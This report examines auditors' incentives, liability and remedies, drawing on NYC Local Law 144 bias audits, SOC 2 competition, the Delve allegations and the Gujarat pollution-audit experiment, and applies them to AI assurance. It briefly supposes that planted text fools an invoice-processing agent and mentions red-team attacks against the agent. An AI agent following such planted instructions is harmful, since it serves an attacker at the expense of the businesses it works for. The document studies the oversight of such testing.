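Much of this reasoning applies to AI assurance, although the guidance itself does not. For example, suppose an assurance firm gives the invoice vendor its attack scanner to run every night. If the firm has to judge a year later whether the vendor's nightly tests are adequate, it will be assessing its own scanner. If the firm finds that planted text fools the agent, reporting this is part of its job, but if it then recommends a guardrail that it sells, a buyer may wonder whether it exaggerated the finding.

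### New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 5 July 2023, makes AI audits compulsory for employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial products.

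The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 14%. The impact ratio for women is 14/20, or 0.70. As a rule of thumb, American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

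The required audit is narrow. The law doesn't require a comparison by disability, so the audit would not reveal it if a tool rejected almost every applicant with a speech impairment. For this reason, *Null Compliance* calls these audits "disparate impact studies".

In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that tips from lawyers and auditors and the Cybersecurity Law Report's own searches had turned up audit results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

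These counts don't show how many of the 391 employers broke the law. An employer has to comply only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice the employer decides whether it does. If it publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is ignoring the law, uses no such tool or has decided its tool isn't covered. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish them.

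The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city for its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself.

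In a review of 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. One company could account for several instances, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the agency often missed problems at companies it reviewed. Waiting for complaints is also a poor way to enforce this law, since a rejected applicant may never learn that an employer used a tool.

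Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year's use could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000. But enforcement is weak, and an employer that thinks the city will never check may still skip the audit.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and in January 2026 DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, but neither the promise nor the advice is evidence that the agency has penalised anyone.

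Illinois avoids one of these weaknesses by using computing power and revenue to define which developers need an audit. A company would find those criteria harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially" assisted a manager. Enforcement is still a problem because only the attorney general can sue.

### Competition on speed and price in SOC 2

Vendors buy SOC 2 reports voluntarily, but many customers refuse to sign a contract without one. If the purchasing department only checks that a report exists, the vendor has little reason to pay for a good one. Suppose a careful audit firm quotes €30,000 and three months, and another quotes €6,000 and two weeks. A vendor that is about to lose a sale will choose the cheaper firm. The careful firm must then cut its hours or lose clients.

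Software has made this competition easier. Compliance platforms collect evidence automatically, for instance by checking every day whether staff use two-step login, and some also introduce clients to auditors. Automated collection can give an auditor better evidence than a few screenshots, but an auditor that receives 200 clients from one platform may fear losing the platform more than any single client. A rule based only on each client's share of the auditor's fees would not cover this dependence on the platform.

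In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance automation start-up, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, the information security standard. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect their real controls. The evidence allegedly included invented board minutes and risk assessments prefilled with default answers, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights.

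Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. Development Corporate reports that Accorp, an audit firm linked to Delve in the allegations, has publicly denied any affiliation with the company. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven. They also can't establish how common bad SOC 2 reports are.

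Delve's defence correctly describes how SOC 2 is meant to work. The accountant who signs the opinion has to gather enough evidence, whoever prepared the files. If a platform supplies minutes of a board meeting, the accountant can ask two directors separately what the board discussed. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that proper SOC 2 work was slow and expensive because auditors spent time with the client's team and went through each control in detail. An AI agent adds work because the auditor also has to find out what the agent can do and how often it fails. A fixed price set for an ordinary software company may leave no time for this.

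### Who can rely on a report and who pays if it is wrong

The vendor signed the contract with the auditor, so it can sue if careless work causes it a loss. The buyer has no such contract, which makes its claim weaker. In financial audits, New York courts have generally let outsiders sue for negligence only if their relationship with the auditor was close to a contract. They have done so since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which the judges feared that one mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims. Many other American states allow claims from a limited group that the accountant knew would rely on the report. In Britain, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) similarly limited auditors' duty to investors. Courts may well apply the same reasoning to AI audits.

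A SOC 2 report names the kinds of reader it is for, such as customers who understand the service. Before the invoice buyer receives a report, the auditor may ask it to sign a letter accepting that the auditor owes it nothing. If it signs, the buyer has no right to compensation from the auditor if the report is wrong, even though the report was written to help it trust the vendor.

Even a buyer with a right to sue must usually prove that the auditor was negligent and that the buyer lost money by relying on the report. A wrong conclusion doesn't prove negligence, because a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fault. If the report covered March to August and the vendor removed the approval rule in October, the auditor would probably owe nothing for a theft in November. The vendor may still be liable under its own contract with the buyer. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed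 certifications may face legal and regulatory exposure.

Under the FRC's guidance for financial audits, an auditor remains fully responsible for an opinion that AI helped to produce, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. An AI assurance firm that uses an AI grader to score its red-team attacks should expect to be held responsible for its findings in the same way.

Disclaimers and liability caps can make careful work unprofitable for auditors. Suppose €20,000 of extra testing would reduce the chance of missing a serious flaw from 6% to 2%, and the flaw would cost buyers €1 million. The testing would prevent an average loss of €40,000, which is more than it costs. But if the contract caps the auditor's liability at €100,000, the testing would save the auditor at most €4,000 in expected claims. The auditor then has a financial reason to do it only if the vendor pays for it or a failure would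 seriously damage the auditor's reputation.

Without a cap on liability, an auditor might refuse the job, since 300 buyers could sue over one mistake. Professional indemnity insurance lets firms accept this risk, but it also moves most of the cost of a mistake to the insurer, which weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging careless firms more or asking to see how they test agents. It could also exclude AI work from the policy, and buyers should check whether it has, because a small testing firm may have no other money to pay them.

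### Remedies and their costs

Each of the main remedies deals with a different weakness.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor rotation | The auditor becomes too close to the client or stops questioning old decisions | The new auditor has to learn the system, and few firms have the skills |
| Separate payment | The auditor fears losing the client's fees | Someone else must collect the money and choose the auditor |
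| Published scope | Exclusions and unfavourable reports stay hidden | Some details could help attackers or competitors |
| Inspection of auditors | Clients can't see careless work, or don't mind it | Inspectors need money, access and AI expertise |
| Ban on joint advisory work | The auditor judges its own advice or hopes to sell more | Clients have fewer firms to choose from |

Financial audits already use rotation. The EU generally limits how long one firm may audit a listed company, and the United States requires a new lead partner after five years. If the invoice vendor changes firms and the new team needs ten extra days at €1,500 a day, the change costs €15,000. The new team may notice a fault the old one had stopped seeing, but it still wants the vendor to hire it again next year. Replacing only the lead auditor would cost less and keep the firm's knowledge of the agent.

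Paying auditors through someone other than the company they audit deals with that problem more directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They don't recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

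Esther Duflo and colleagues tested changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in an experiment published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the researchers changed payment, selection and checking together, the experiment doesn't show how much separate payment would achieve by itself. Repeating an AI audit is also harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

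Publishing an audit's scope is much less risky than publishing its findings. The vendor could disclose the auditor's name, the dates, the versions tested, what the audit excluded and who paid, without revealing which attacks worked. Brundage and colleagues accept that details of an audit's scope may need to stay secret, but want the public to know who did the work, when, why and how. If auditors also entered each job in a public register before starting it, readers could see when a vendor had hired three testers but published only one report.

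Inspecting auditors would help most against cheap, careless audits. American accounting firms that do SOC 2 examinations already undergo peer review, usually every three years, but the reviewed firm normally chooses and pays the reviewer. Financial auditors of American public companies face a stronger check from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. An inspector checking the audit of the invoice agent could rerun 20 of the attacks in the auditor's records and compare the results.

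Governments may not want to pay for this or make companies pay. In January 2026, Britain dropped a planned audit reform bill to "avoid significant new costs to firms", according to City AM. Officials had been considering the reform since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. New York's experience also shows that an inspector with too little initiative or expertise can miss most of the problems.

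Banning firms from auditing any vendor they have ever advised would remove the conflict in the case of the €1,000 limit and restrict combined roles such as AIUC's. But very few people can test AI agents well, so the vendor might then have to choose a firm that doesn't understand agents. A narrower ban on auditing any control the firm designed, installed or operates would prevent the worst conflicts and leave more firms available. The firm could still be tempted to please a client that buys other advice from it, so it should at least disclose those fees in the report.
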